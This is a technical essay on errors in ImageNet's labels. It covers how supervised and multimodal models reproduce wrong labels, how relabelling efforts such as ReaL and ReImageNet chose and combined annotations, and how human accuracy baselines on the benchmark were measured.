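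The relabelling by Volkov and colleagues allows a similar comparison for newer models. Their annotators marked the objects that a person notices immediately. In 323 images with several valid labels, all the marked objects belong to one class. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 named that class in 79.6% of these images and Google's Gemma 4 in 82.0%, compared with 74.3% for EVA-02 and 63.2% for EfficientNetV2, both supervised classifiers. But across all images with several valid labels, if any of those labels counts as correct, EVA-02 scores 91.1% and GPT-5.4 scores 77.2%. EVA-02's large advantage in naming something in the picture apparently doesn't extend to naming what people notice first.

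This is what one would expect from a model that has learned ImageNet's labelling habits, but the evidence is weak. GPT-5.4 leads EVA-02 by only 17 images. The prompt also told the language models to name the dominant object, an instruction that EVA-02 can't take, and Qwen3-VL, a language model from Alibaba, scored only 67.8% with the same prompt. EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 also name the largest object in the picture about equally often, in roughly two thirds of their valid answers.

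### Class pairs that no model can separate

Tsipras and colleagues also looked at pairs of classes that annotators mix up, where the annotators accept both labels for images of either class. Models still did well on some of these pairs. On others, even the best models had an accuracy below 40%, newer models were hardly better than older ones, and none did much better than chance at choosing between the two names. A model would score 40% if it gave one of the two names for 80% of the images and chose between them at random.

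The difference probably comes from what the image searches returned. If the searches for "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit" returned the same mixture of swimsuits, no amount of training can teach a model to tell from a picture which label was recorded. If two searches returned different mixtures, a model can learn to tell the labels apart even when annotators can't. Annotators accept both labels in either case, so their votes change little.

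The inseparable pairs are a useful control for the other tests. If the test labels had leaked into the models' training data, the models could have matched the labels of these pairs too. The models failed to do so, which suggests that they matched the recorded labels elsewhere by using something in the pictures.

Kirichenko and colleagues write that ImageNet models often beat chance on near-identical classes, and they attribute this to small statistical differences and quirks of the labelling. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding of Tsipras and colleagues, since some pairs of searches will have returned different pictures and others won't. Kirichenko and colleagues did not set out to measure this effect. Their "sunglasses" result shows a change in the preferred name, so it belongs in the second row of the table above rather than the third.

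A model that beats chance on a pair of interchangeable labels may still be recognising the object. Kisel and colleagues (2026) treat "bookstore" and "library" as interchangeable because the two are hard to tell apart from the inside unless something like a cash register is visible. A model that relies on the cash register predicts the recorded label by correctly identifying the shop, while one that relies on a white background is only predicting the label.

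### Labels that later annotators rejected

A more direct test is whether models reproduce wrong labels. Volkov and colleagues scored ten models against both the recorded labels and their own new ones, leaving out images that show no ImageNet class. The new labels raised the scores of the three multimodal language models by 5.1 to 6.1 points, but raised EVA-02's by 0.05 points, from 91.33% to 91.38%.

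The small change for EVA-02 conceals a lot of movement. The 48,114 images fall into three groups:

- On 28,685 images, the recorded label is the only valid one.
- On 15,279 images, it is one of several valid labels.
- On 4,150 images, the new annotators rejected it.

The team's scoring treats synonyms such as "laptop" and "notebook" as interchangeable. So when the recorded label is valid, an answer that matches it is also correct under the new labels. In the first two groups, matches therefore can't outnumber correct answers.

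EVA-02 matched the recorded label on 91.33% of the 48,114 images, or about 43,943. It was correct on 27,799 images in the first group (96.91%) and 14,772 in the second (96.68%), so at most about 42,570 of its matches are in those two groups. The third group must contain at least the remaining 1,370 or so, which means EVA-02 reproduced at least about a third of the 4,150 rejected labels. It lost credit for these under the new labels but gained almost exactly as much on other images.

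The same arithmetic gives no minimum for GPT-5.4. It matched about 34,902 recorded labels and gave about 35,525 correct answers in the first two groups, so all of its matches could be in those groups. It may still have reproduced many rejected labels, because the number of correct answers is only a loose upper limit on the matches in those groups. When a picture has several valid labels, the model can be correct by naming an object other than the recorded one.

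Some of the 4,150 rejected labels may only be synonyms of the new ones. *Hard or Mislabeled?*, which accepts synonyms, puts the share of wrong labels at 11.1% instead of about 12%, a difference of roughly 480 images. Even if EVA-02 predicted the recorded label for all of them, nearly 900 reproduced errors would remain.

Kisel and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of the relabelling, which covers 625 classes. Their figures give a count instead of a minimum, because they report how often each model is correct under both sets of labels. Subtracting this from the model's total matches with the recorded labels gives the number of images where the model gave the recorded label but the new annotators judged it wrong. The table shows these counts for the 2,972 images with rejected labels, accurate to within a few images.

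| Model | Gave the rejected label | Gave a new, valid label | Gave another answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02 | 1,800 | 840 | 332 |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 1,713 | 869 | 390 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 1,416 | 1,025 | 531 |
| GPT-4o | 1,128 | 1,131 | 713 |
| Qwen3-VL | 897 | 1,163 | 912 |

The two supervised classifiers gave the rejected label about twice as often as a valid one. GPT-4o gave the two about equally often. SigLIP 2, which was trained on pictures and text from the web and classifies by matching a picture to class names, fell in between.

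These figures also allow a version of the oracle test that doesn't depend on single classes. On the 10,756 images where the recorded label is one of several valid ones, a random choice among them would match at most half. EVA-02 matched at least 80%, under the least favourable assumptions about its matches on other images. But GPT-4o, which was told to name the main subject, matched at least 59%. Beating the oracle therefore doesn't require training on ImageNet's labels, and naming the main subject probably accounts for a good part of the advantage over the oracle.

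### Learned errors, shared errors and wrong corrections

EVA-02's 1,800 rejected labels are not all errors it learned from ImageNet. Models and annotators may confuse the same lookalikes. A sidewinder that looks like a Saharan horned viper to a person may look like one to a model too, whatever its training. SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o were not specifically trained on ImageNet's labels, but reproduced 48% and 38% of the rejected ones.

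Subtracting SigLIP 2's figure as an estimate of ordinary confusion leaves 384 images for EVA-02, or 13% of the rejected labels. This estimate may be too low, because image searches also rely on the text around pictures, and SigLIP 2 may have learned some of the same mislabelling from the web.

Ordinary confusion also doesn't easily explain why EVA-02 gives fewer valid answers than SigLIP 2 on images with rejected labels. EVA-02 is more accurate on images whose recorded label is the only valid one, at 96.4% against 92.6%, so it should confuse fewer lookalikes.

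But the pattern would also appear if the new labels were wrong and the recorded ones right, since the best model would then often give the recorded label and get no credit for it. Kisel and colleagues (2026) had annotators re-examine the disputed images and found that, where an image had a single new label, that label was completely wrong 50.6% of the time. In some of these cases the recorded label was wrong too, and the correct answer was a third label. Those 625 classes also leave out most wild animals. Volkov and colleagues' complete version includes them, but its annotators are not wildlife experts.

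To tell these explanations apart, we need images that an expert has labelled, and models that are about equally good at the task but differ in whether they learned from ImageNet's labels. We have both, on a small scale, for the four weasel-family classes. The expert assigned one of the four classes to 159 of their validation images, with "black-footed ferret" renamed "domestic ferret" to match the images in that class. The recorded label was right for 112 of these images and wrong for 47.

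EVA-02, SigLIP 2 and GPT-4o did about equally well on the 112 correctly labelled images, getting 90%, 93% and 88% right. On the 47 mislabelled images, EVA-02 reproduced the wrong label 16 times, SigLIP 2 four times and GPT-4o three times. The other two supervised classifiers, EfficientNet-L2 and EfficientNetV2, reproduced it 18 and 15 times.

Two versions of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, allow a closer comparison. One finds the 11 most similar ImageNet training images and uses their labels to choose an answer. It reproduced 15 of the 47 wrong labels. The other matches pictures to class names without using ImageNet's labels, and it reproduced seven. This is consistent with the earlier comparison, although the two versions also differ in size, which could explain some of the gap.

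Many of these errors involve pet ferrets, which appear in 65 of the 159 images. The recorded label is "weasel", "mink" or "polecat" for 25 of those 65. GPT-4o identified all 65 as domestic ferrets and SigLIP 2 identified 59, while EVA-02 identified only 39. GPT-4o and SigLIP 2 had some advantage because they used the corrected class name, whereas EVA-02 had to learn the class from its training images. If many of the "polecat" training images also show pet ferrets, EVA-02 has learned to label some pet ferrets as polecats.

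So supervised classifiers learn wrong labels and repeat them on new images. We can't estimate from the weasels how many of the 1,370 reproduced labels arose this way, since these four classes have a far larger share of wrong labels than ImageNet as a whole. To find out, experts could label a random sample of the 4,150 disputed images without seeing the recorded labels or any model's answers. Researchers could also train two copies of a network on the same photographs, one with the original labels and one with corrected labels. If the second copy reproduced far fewer of the rejected labels, the first must have learned them. This would require corrected training labels, but Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the validation set.

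Neither experiment would reveal cues like the white background, which help a model choose between two valid labels. Changing the surroundings while keeping the object can reveal them. Volkov and colleagues cut every labelled object out of its picture and tested the models on the pieces. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 58.0%, and that of the largest SigLIP 2 from 89.0% to 71.4%. They also tested looser crops, which kept as much of the surroundings as possible without including a second labelled object. On these, EVA-02 scored 77.8% and SigLIP 2 78.9%, so EVA-02's lead disappeared.

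EVA-02 may have lost cues to the recorded label, but it may also handle crops poorly. Volkov and colleagues favour the second explanation for the tight crops, because supervised classifiers train on whole photographs and the cut-out objects are often small. Surroundings can also be valid evidence about an object, as the cash register is for a bookstore. A fairer test would keep the object at its original size and replace only the background, using backgrounds from photographs returned by a different search query.

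## Relabelling a test set: procedures, choices and remaining errors

The comparisons so far rely on new labels for ImageNet's validation images, and those labels also come from a labelling procedure. Relabelling a test set means choosing which labels to consider for each image, whom to ask, how to combine their answers and how to score a model against the result, and all of these choices affect which models do well.

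### Proposing candidate labels

Comparing each of 50,000 images with 1,000 class names is impractical, so the first step is to shorten the list of names for each image. Beyer and colleagues used models to do this when they made ReaL, their "reassessed labels" for the ImageNet validation set. They started with 19 image models that differed in design, training method and training data. Each image's candidate labels included its recorded label and every model's top prediction.

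To catch second and third objects, the team ranked each model's scores for all 50 million combinations of image and class and kept the top 150,000, about three per image. They did this once with the raw scores and once with the probabilities, and dropped any extra candidate that turned up only once.

This gave an average of 13 candidates per image, most of them wrong. Five computer vision experts then labelled 256 images by choosing from these candidates, and the team searched all combinations of the 19 models for the most precise one that covered at least 97% of the experts' labels. The selected six models covered 97.1% with 7.4 candidates per image, of which 28.3% were valid. The true coverage is probably lower, because the experts couldn't choose objects that all 19 models had overlooked, so those objects don't count as missing.

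Annotators can't accept a label they never see, and this favours the models that proposed the candidates. Suppose an old model and a new one both name something in the picture 95% of the time. If the old model is one of the six that proposed candidates, annotators considered all its first answers. If 3% of the new model's correct answers were never candidates, it scores only 92.2%. The real loss is probably smaller, since a model's first answer is usually an obvious object and the missing labels are probably obscure ones. But on a nearly saturated benchmark, one point can separate several models.

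### Asking people, and skipping half the images

Beyer and colleagues kept an image's recorded label if all the models predicted it. This halved the work, leaving 24,889 images for people to check, but nobody checked the other 25,111.

Agreement among models is weak evidence that a label is correct when they all learned from the same mislabelled training images. In the "black-footed ferret" class, for example, 40 of the 50 images show domestic ferrets. According to Kisel and colleagues (2026), the supervised classifiers EVA-02 and EfficientNet-L2 each gave the recorded label for 37 of the 50, so they both matched it on at least 24 of the same images, and at least 14 of those show domestic ferrets. Neither model was among the six used for ReaL, but those six had also learned from ImageNet's labels. A relabelling that skips images where the models agree with the recorded label leaves in place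 the errors they learned in training.

For the remaining images, each task showed annotators one image with up to eight candidate labels. For each label, they answered yes if they were 95% sure it applied, no if they were 95% sure it didn't, and maybe otherwise. The team split longer lists into several tasks, keeping related classes together. Five annotators completed each of the 37,988 tasks. Unlike the original annotators, they could compare "quill" with "feather boa" before accepting either.

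### Combining the answers

The simplest way to combine five answers is a majority vote. When Beyer and colleagues tried this, 90.8% of the accepted labels were ones the experts had also chosen, but the accepted labels included only 71.8% of the experts' labels. They got better results with a method that weights annotators by their estimated reliability.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method that estimates how often each observer makes each kind of mistake, even when nobody knows the true answers. They designed it for medical records, where several doctors may note different answers from the same patient.

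Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give a small example, whose numbers we can apply to the question of whether a picture contains a desk. Suppose 20% of the pictures do, and three annotators answer as follows:

| Annotator | Says yes if there is a desk | Says yes if there is no desk | Answer for this picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 75% | 40% | Yes |
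| Second | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| Third | 90% | 20% | No |

The majority says there is a desk. To get the probability, multiply the share of pictures with a desk by the chance of each answer if there is one, then do the same for pictures without a desk:

desk: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

no desk: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

The probability that the picture contains a desk is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or about 11%. It is low partly because the first two annotators often see desks that aren't there, while the third rarely misses one. Desks are also rare, but even if half of all pictures contained one, the probability would be only 34%.

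In practice, nobody knows these percentages at the start. A common first step is to treat the majority answers as true and count how often each annotator disagrees with them. The method then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

The method handles careless annotators well. Someone who says yes to 90% of questions, whatever the picture shows, gets a full vote under majority rule but has no influence under this method. A biased annotator can still be useful, because the method learns to discount the answer they give too readily.

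The method assumes that, given the true answer, annotators make mistakes independently. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and acknowledges that it simplifies reality. The assumption fails for lookalike species. Suppose five annotators, each right 90% of the time, all label a pet ferret as a black-footed ferret. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the method calculates odds of 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of the wrong label. But if all five share one misconception, their answers together provide no more evidence than a single answer. The method would also treat a zoologist who disagreed with them as unreliable and give the zoologist's answers less weight.

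Beyer and colleagues knew that their annotators struggled with animals, so for images originally labelled as animals they added that label as a sixth vote. They reasoned that many of these images came from websites run by experts. The extra vote helps when the website identified the animal correctly, but for the ferrets it reinforces the mistake. In a follow-up check, the team found the new labels about as good as the old ones for fine distinctions between animals, and much better for other images.

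### The scoring rule

The procedure produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The other 3,163 images received no label, and Beyer and colleagues left them out. ReaL accuracy is multi-label accuracy measured with these labels.

Volkov and colleagues found that accuracy under this rule hardly changed with the number of accepted labels, although more labels might be expected to make an image easier. This is probably because images with many labels tend to show cluttered scenes with small objects.

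Relabellers also make a less visible choice about how to score images that have no valid label. Volkov and colleagues leave them out, as ReaL does, while Kisel and colleagues (2026) count any answer to them as correct. If 3.8% of images have no valid label, counting them as correct raises a score of 91% on the rest to 91.3%, and a score of 78% to 78.8%. With the same answers from both models, the gap between them shrinks by half a point.

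### ReImageNet: seven annotators and changing definitions

In 2026, Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole validation set from scratch and called the result ReImageNet. They recruited and trained seven annotators, aged 16 to 50, rather than using anonymous workers. The group included geology specialists as well as dog and car enthusiasts, and one lead annotator stayed throughout.

They divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups of related classes, with a median of seven per group, so that an annotator had to keep only a few easily confused classes in mind at a time. The largest group, birds, had 59 classes. Where possible, annotators worked on subjects they already knew.

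Before labelling, annotators looked through the images in each class and wrote a working definition from them, whereas the original procedure started with a definition. For example, WordNet defines the class "ear" as a spike of grain, but nearly all the images in the class show corn. In such cases the team preferred renaming the class to discarding its images.

Annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it. The software offered optional suggestions: up to five boxes from one model and the 20 most likely classes from another, OpenCLIP, with example images for each class. Annotators could mark an object as uncertain, and they used the naturalists' website iNaturalist to identify species.

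The team had expected to fix the rules in advance, using its earlier study of ImageNet's flaws. But new questions kept coming up, such as whether a toy gun is a gun or a face in a mirror counts as a face. Some arose in the group chat, and others when several annotators unknowingly received the same images as a consistency check. The team revised definitions during the work and added tags for toys and drawings, reflections, and objects that a person can identify only by reading text.

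The results for the 50,000 images were:

| New labels for the image | Recorded label is among them | Recorded label is not among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 28,685 | 2,763 |
| Several | 15,279 | 1,387 |
| None | – | 1,886 |

The right-hand column adds up to 6,036 images, which is where the figure of about 12% wrong labels comes from. Nearly a third of these images (3.8% of the whole set) show nothing from any ImageNet class, so they cannot be correctly relabelled using the existing classes. Another 33.3% of the set has several valid labels. About half of those images have exactly two, and 970 have six or more.

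These numbers may still change. When Volkov and colleagues published, annotators were going through the images a second time with the final rules, and the team expected only minor refinements.

### Why relabelling efforts disagree

Volkov and colleagues also sorted the labels from earlier efforts, including Shankar and colleagues' relabelling of 20,000 images, into the same categories. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

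| Relabelling | Images covered | Several valid labels | Recorded label replaced | No valid label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReaL | 50,000 | 14.9% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 18.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 21.6% | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| ReImageNet | 50,000 | 33.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% |

A fifth effort, by Northcutt and colleagues, found several labels in an even lower share of images, 11.0%. But it covers only 5,440 images that an automatic method had flagged as likely errors, so this share is weak evidence about the whole set.

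Much of the difference between ReaL and ReImageNet comes from the images that nobody checked for ReaL. These images kept their one recorded label, so all 7,443 ReaL images with several labels are among the 24,889 that people checked. That is 30% of the checked images, close to the share of images with several labels in the whole of ReImageNet.

The share of ImageNet images with several labels also depends on how closely annotators look, so there is no single true percentage. The ReImageNet team first asked for every visible object. Annotators zoomed in and found a sock in a photograph of a fountain, and a minivan in one of a balloon. Some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings. Because the labels depended on each annotator's patience, the team changed the rule to objects that a person notices immediately. Volkov and colleagues attribute their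 high share of images with several labels partly to the earlier rule.

Rules about class names also affect which labels an image gets. In ReImageNet, every image of an agaric, a type of mushroom, automatically gets the label "mushroom" as well, and a woollen cardigan gets both "cardigan" and "wool". Its annotators picked only one of two synonyms, such as "laptop" and "notebook", whereas ReaL often lists both. Tsipras and colleagues had people choose one name per object, so their high share of replaced labels probably includes many cases where annotators preferred a synonym.

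The efforts also disagree about individual images. Kisel and colleagues (2024) found that 57.2% of the validation set had been reviewed by more than one study, but the studies gave identical labels to only 33% of the set. They therefore disagreed on about two in five of the images they shared. Where they agreed, the recorded label was correct nearly 94% of the time. The images they agree on are thus mostly easy, and a test set limited to them would barely test models on confusable images.

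Some images don't contain enough information to determine the correct label. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of white cream on someone's skin. They labelled one as sunscreen because the person is on a beach, and the other as face paint because of the stripes and the festival in the background, but admit that either label could fit either picture.

### Species need experts

Wild animals make up 269 of ImageNet's classes, or 27%. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, had 20 specialists check all 13,450 validation images in these classes. Each specialist had at least graduate-level training in the relevant group of animals. Up to three specialists checked each image independently, and a tie counted in favour of the recorded label.

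They judged 12.3% of the labels wrong, from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles. In 16 classes, at least half of the images were mislabelled, and in five of them more than 90% were.

Many of the errors come from ambiguous class names. In the "goldfinch" class, 90% of the images are wrong, mostly because they show the American goldfinch instead of the European species that the class refers to. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" also means any young fox, and 92% of the images in that class show young foxes of other species. "Leaf beetle" refers to one family of beetles, but 52% of the images in that class are wrong, mostly because they show other beetles sitting on leaves. An untrained annotator who sees a beetle on a leaf has good reason to accept the label "leaf beetle", and other untrained annotators would make the same mistake.

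The ReImageNet annotators were better prepared than untrained workers, but they weren't wildlife experts. Volkov and colleagues list this lack of expertise as one of the limitations of their labels.

Hiring experts can be fairly inexpensive. Luccioni and Rolnick paid them the equivalent of about $50 an hour, and the whole audit cost nearly $10,000, or about 75 cents per image. But experts can't label every image. The specialist whom Kisel and colleagues hired for the weasel family found 30% of the "mink" images too blurred, distant or obscured to identify. Experts may also use words differently from other people. One insect specialist told Luccioni and Rolnick that katydids aren't strictly crickets, but that calling one a cricket isn't necessarily wrong, since British people call them bush-crickets.

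The specialists also found 11.5% of the wildlife classes unclear and 11.9% overlapping with another class. For example, meerkat and mongoose are separate classes, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. Many of the mislabelled images show a species that has no class. Luccioni and Rolnick therefore concluded that relabelling is not enough and that many images need replacing.

### Models as labellers

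A model may recognise more species than a non-expert, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Kisel and colleagues (2026) tested how useful this is in a case study with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They took the 2,972 images whose recorded label the annotators had rejected in their earlier, partial relabelling. The annotators looked at these images again with four sets of labels: their team's first-pass labels, the recorded label, GPT-4o's answer and SigLIP 2's. The order was random, and the sources were hidden.

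For about half of the images, GPT-4o gave a valid class name that did not match the first-pass labels. The table shows what the annotators decided for these images. Some of the figures are calculated by subtraction from the totals that Kisel and colleagues give.

| Decision in the second pass | One first-pass label (about 990 images) | Several first-pass labels (about 530 images) |
| --- | --- | --- |
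| Replaced them with GPT-4o's answer | 34.1% | 5.7% |
| Combined them with GPT-4o's answer | 18.5% | 43.8% |
| Kept them without GPT-4o's answer | 30.9% | 47.5% |
| Chose something else | 16.5% | 3.0% |

When GPT-4o's answer differed from an image's only first-pass label, the trained annotators replaced their own team's label with it in 52.6% of cases. In the other disputes, they accepted GPT-4o's answer 49.5% of the time. The model clearly found mistakes that one careful pass had missed.

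GPT-4o was also wrong about half the time, so accepting all its answers would have added hundreds of new errors. These images were unusually hard, so neither its error rate nor the annotators' applies to ImageNet as a whole. Some of the GPT-4o answers that were accepted may also have been the original labels, in which case the second pass only undid a bad correction.

Volkov and colleagues conclude from their case study that people and models together label better than either alone. This is plausible, but the study judges accuracy against labels that people chose after seeing the models' answers. If those answers swayed them, the models would look more accurate than they are. A simple test would be to mix in plausible wrong labels and count how often annotators accept them.

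Experiments on other tasks suggest that a model's suggestions do influence annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers labelling ambiguous texts were drawn towards a language model's suggestions. It is not yet known whether experts resist better. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked an AI system's annotations of emissions tables. They corrected fewer errors when they had to supply the right answer than when they only had to flag a mistake, and bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

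ReImageNet's second pass also makes it easier to accept a model's suggestion than to correct it. An annotator can accept a model's box with a click, but has to draw a new one to record anything else. The suggestions now come from multimodal language models, so the finished labels may slightly favour such models, much as ReaL's candidates favoured the six models that proposed them.

One remedy is to show annotators the model's output only after they have recorded their own judgement. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels texts by what they reveal about the speaker, used this procedure, and the model's output still revealed omissions. For example, annotators had missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" suggests the speaker might be vegetarian.

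The main argument for leaving people out entirely is cost. *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (2026) puts the cost of labelling by model at as little as a thousandth of the human cost, with 50% to 80% of the quality. Classifiers trained on the models' labels still reached over 90% of the performance of those trained on human labels. That may be good enough for training, where scattered errors partly cancel out, but in a test set each wrong label counts against a model that classifies the image correctly.

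Having several models vote on labels doesn't necessarily help, because the models may share mistakes. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared many sets of model-generated labels for YouTube replies with manual labels. The models agreed with people on the easiest fifth of the replies, but on the rest they agreed more with each other than with people. A benchmark with labels like these would give a new model a higher score for resembling the models that labelled it, and a person who answered correctly could score lower.

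### Errors in derived test sets

Researchers have built many other test sets from ImageNet. Some reuse its validation images, for example with added blur or noise, and therefore inherit every wrong label. Others use new images but keep the class list, so they inherit the confusion between "sunglass" and "sunglasses", along with new errors.

Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of label errors in six sets of the second kind without relabelling them. They used two models whose mistakes have little in common, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, and examined the images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet, the new labels differed from this shared answer 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 new images collected by Recht and colleagues, the recorded labels differed from it on 11.15% of 6,801 such images. If the models share a wrong answer equally often on both sets,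 the extra 6.41 percentage points must come from wrong labels, about 436 in total. The same calculation gives 2,861 wrong labels among the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch and 433 among the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A.

These figures may be too high, although Volkov and colleagues call them lower bounds. On ImageNet, the shared answer counts as right if it matches any valid label, while the other sets mostly store one label per image. So some of the 436 are probably images like the desk photograph, whose recorded label is valid but incomplete. The assumption of equal model errors is also doubtful for ImageNet-A, because its makers selected photographs that image classifiers got wrong. The assumption is most reasonable for ImageNetV2, which closely follows ImageNet's original procedure.

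## Comparing models with people when people wrote the answers

Researchers often judge a benchmark score by comparing it with a human score. For ImageNet, the usual human figure is a top-5 error of 5.1%, meaning that all five guesses missed the recorded label on 5.1% of the images. Russakovsky and colleagues published this figure in their paper on the competition. It came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, a co-author of the paper who shared an office with the organisers at Stanford University.

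### One person and 1,500 images

Google's network GoogLeNet won the 2014 competition with a top-5 error of 6.7%. Karpathy (2014), in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, describes building a web page to find out what people would score. The page showed a test image next to the list of 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each. Even colleagues who had worked on the competition found the task extremely hard. He then used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 classes, but people still had error rates of up to 13% to 15%.

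Karpathy eventually did the labelling himself. He practised on 500 validation images and then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute. A second expert, who had trained less, labelled fewer than 300 images and got about 12% of them wrong. Karpathy's page for the labelling tool attributes the 5.1% error rate to "our best annotators", but only he achieved that rate.

On his 1,500 images, GoogLeNet had an error of 6.8%, so it missed about 102 images and he missed about 76. He sorted most of his misses by cause:

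- 28 were fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds.
- 18 happened because he didn't realise that the right class was on the list.
- 12 were pictures with several objects.
- About five had a wrong recorded label.
- Four happened because 13 examples didn't show how varied a class was. For example, a person who has seen only black Kelpies may reject a brown one.

Not knowing the classes well enough caused 22 of Karpathy's errors, or 29%. Without them, his error rate would have been 3.6%. GoogLeNet had learned the classes from 1.2 million labelled pictures, but it missed 22 images because the object was small or thin, while Karpathy missed none for that reason.

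In early 2015, a network with a top-5 error of 4.94% prompted the first claims of superhuman accuracy on ImageNet. Its error was 0.16 points lower than Karpathy's, but his score was based on 1,500 images and so has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. He added a note to his post that February: "Human accuracy is not a point. It lives on a tradeoff curve." People make fewer errors with more effort and expertise. He guessed that a group of very dedicated experts might get down to 3%, with an optimistic limit of about 2%.

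*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports that five people with no training tried Karpathy's page and had error rates of 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The network AlexNet had already beaten that median in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3%. The year models reached "human level" therefore shifts by three years depending on which people we compare them with.

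### Five people with a 400-page guide

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested more people, trained them better and gave credit for any valid label. Three members of the team collected the top answers of 72 models on 40,683 images, about half from the validation set and half from ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues' replication of it. They then spent three months judging each of the 182,597 distinct answers correct or incorrect. The resulting score is a form of multi-label accuracy.

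Five of the paper's authors then trained for the test on 3,000 other validation images. They practiced on groups such as terriers and monkeys, with immediate feedback, and wrote a 400-page guide to telling the classes apart. A dog-show judge with 20 years of experience helped with the hardest dogs. The test consisted of 1,000 validation images and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, shuffled together. Participants could consult the guide and 100 training images per class, and they typically spent about 36 hours on the test.

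The table shows their multi-label accuracy and that of the best model, a network trained on a billion Instagram pictures as well as on ImageNet.

| | ImageNet, all classes | ImageNetV2, all classes | ImageNet, objects only | ImageNetV2, objects only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
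| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |

On the original images, the model's accuracy was within the range of the five people's scores. All five people outscored the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 points, so the first claims of superhuman accuracy were premature if "human" means a well-trained person.

On the 590 classes of objects, every person beat the best model. On the other 410 classes, mostly animals, the scores imply about 96% for the model and between 85% and 95% for the people. The ten images that all five people got wrong show nine dogs and a monkey. Of the 27 images that all 72 models got wrong, 19 show objects, including a cup and a nail. Like Karpathy, these people lost points mostly because they didn't know breeds and species.

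The best model scored 5.9 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original images, and the other models lost about 5 to 8 points. No person's score changed by more than a point. Any valid answer counts on both sets, so the models' loss can't come only from being worse at guessing which valid label the dataset's makers recorded. The models seem to depend on features of the original pictures that people don't need. The new pictures may also be slightly harder, in a way that hardly affects people who recognise almost every object. Person A made more errors than the others, so harder pictures could have lowered A's score more, but those errors were mostly about animals, where knowing the species matters more than the quality of the photograph.

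Some of the people who took this test had also written its answer key. To limit this problem, the three original reviewers did not look at the images for six months, and the team added two people, D and E, who had never seen them. E got the highest score on the original images. But all five then reviewed the people's new answers, mixed with answers from models so that nobody knew the source. If the group shared a mistaken belief about a species, the key would count answers based on it as correct.

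### Later models on the same images

By 2022, models had passed person E overall. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues scored a model called Greedy Soups on the same 1,000 validation images, using updated labels, in *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022). The model reached 98.6%, compared with 97.4% for E. It led by 98.4% to 95.4% on animals and other organisms, but E led by 99.0% to 98.8% on objects, a difference of about one image.

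The update may have slightly favoured the models. A panel of five re-examined the images that two models, Greedy Soups and ViT-3B, had apparently got wrong, and often decided that the model was right. For ViT-3B, a final round of review overturned 154 of 536 answers that reviewers had already judged wrong. E's wrong answers received the same review only if one of the models had also missed the image. If the panel had overturned the same share of E's 26 errors, E would have scored about 98.1%, and the model's lead would have shrunk from twelve images to about five.

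Greedy Soups also made mistakes that people would rarely make. It had 249 errors left on the 20,000 validation images with reviewed labels, and the panel judged 36% of those errors obviously wrong to anyone who understands the classes. ViT-3B made this kind of mistake when it mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. A model can score higher on average than the best person and still fail on pictures that most people find easy.

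### A consistent model against an inconsistent person

Most benchmarks don't have lists of valid answers, and they score people and models against a single recorded label. A model can therefore score higher than people without recognising anything better than they do.

In the 60/40 example, annotators agree on 90% of the images and split on the other 10%. The table compares a new annotator with a model that always gives the more common answer, for three ways of choosing the recorded label.

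| Recorded label | One person | Model that gives the more common answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One annotator's answer | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| Majority of five annotators | 95.4% | 96.8% |
| Majority of a large crowd | 96.0% | 100% |

The person and the model give the same kinds of answers in every row. Only the way of choosing the recorded label changes, and the model's lead grows from 0.8 to 4 points.

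On 50,000 images, 4 points are 2,000 images. A model that gains those 2,000 on the 5,000 images without a clear answer could misidentify 1,900 of the 45,000 clear images, all of which people get right, and still outscore a person by 100 images. It would look superhuman despite being less accurate than people on the clear images.

The model's lead disappears if the human answers are also decided by majority vote, since a second large crowd would choose the same answer as the first on almost every image. Readers therefore need to know whether the human score comes from one person or a group.

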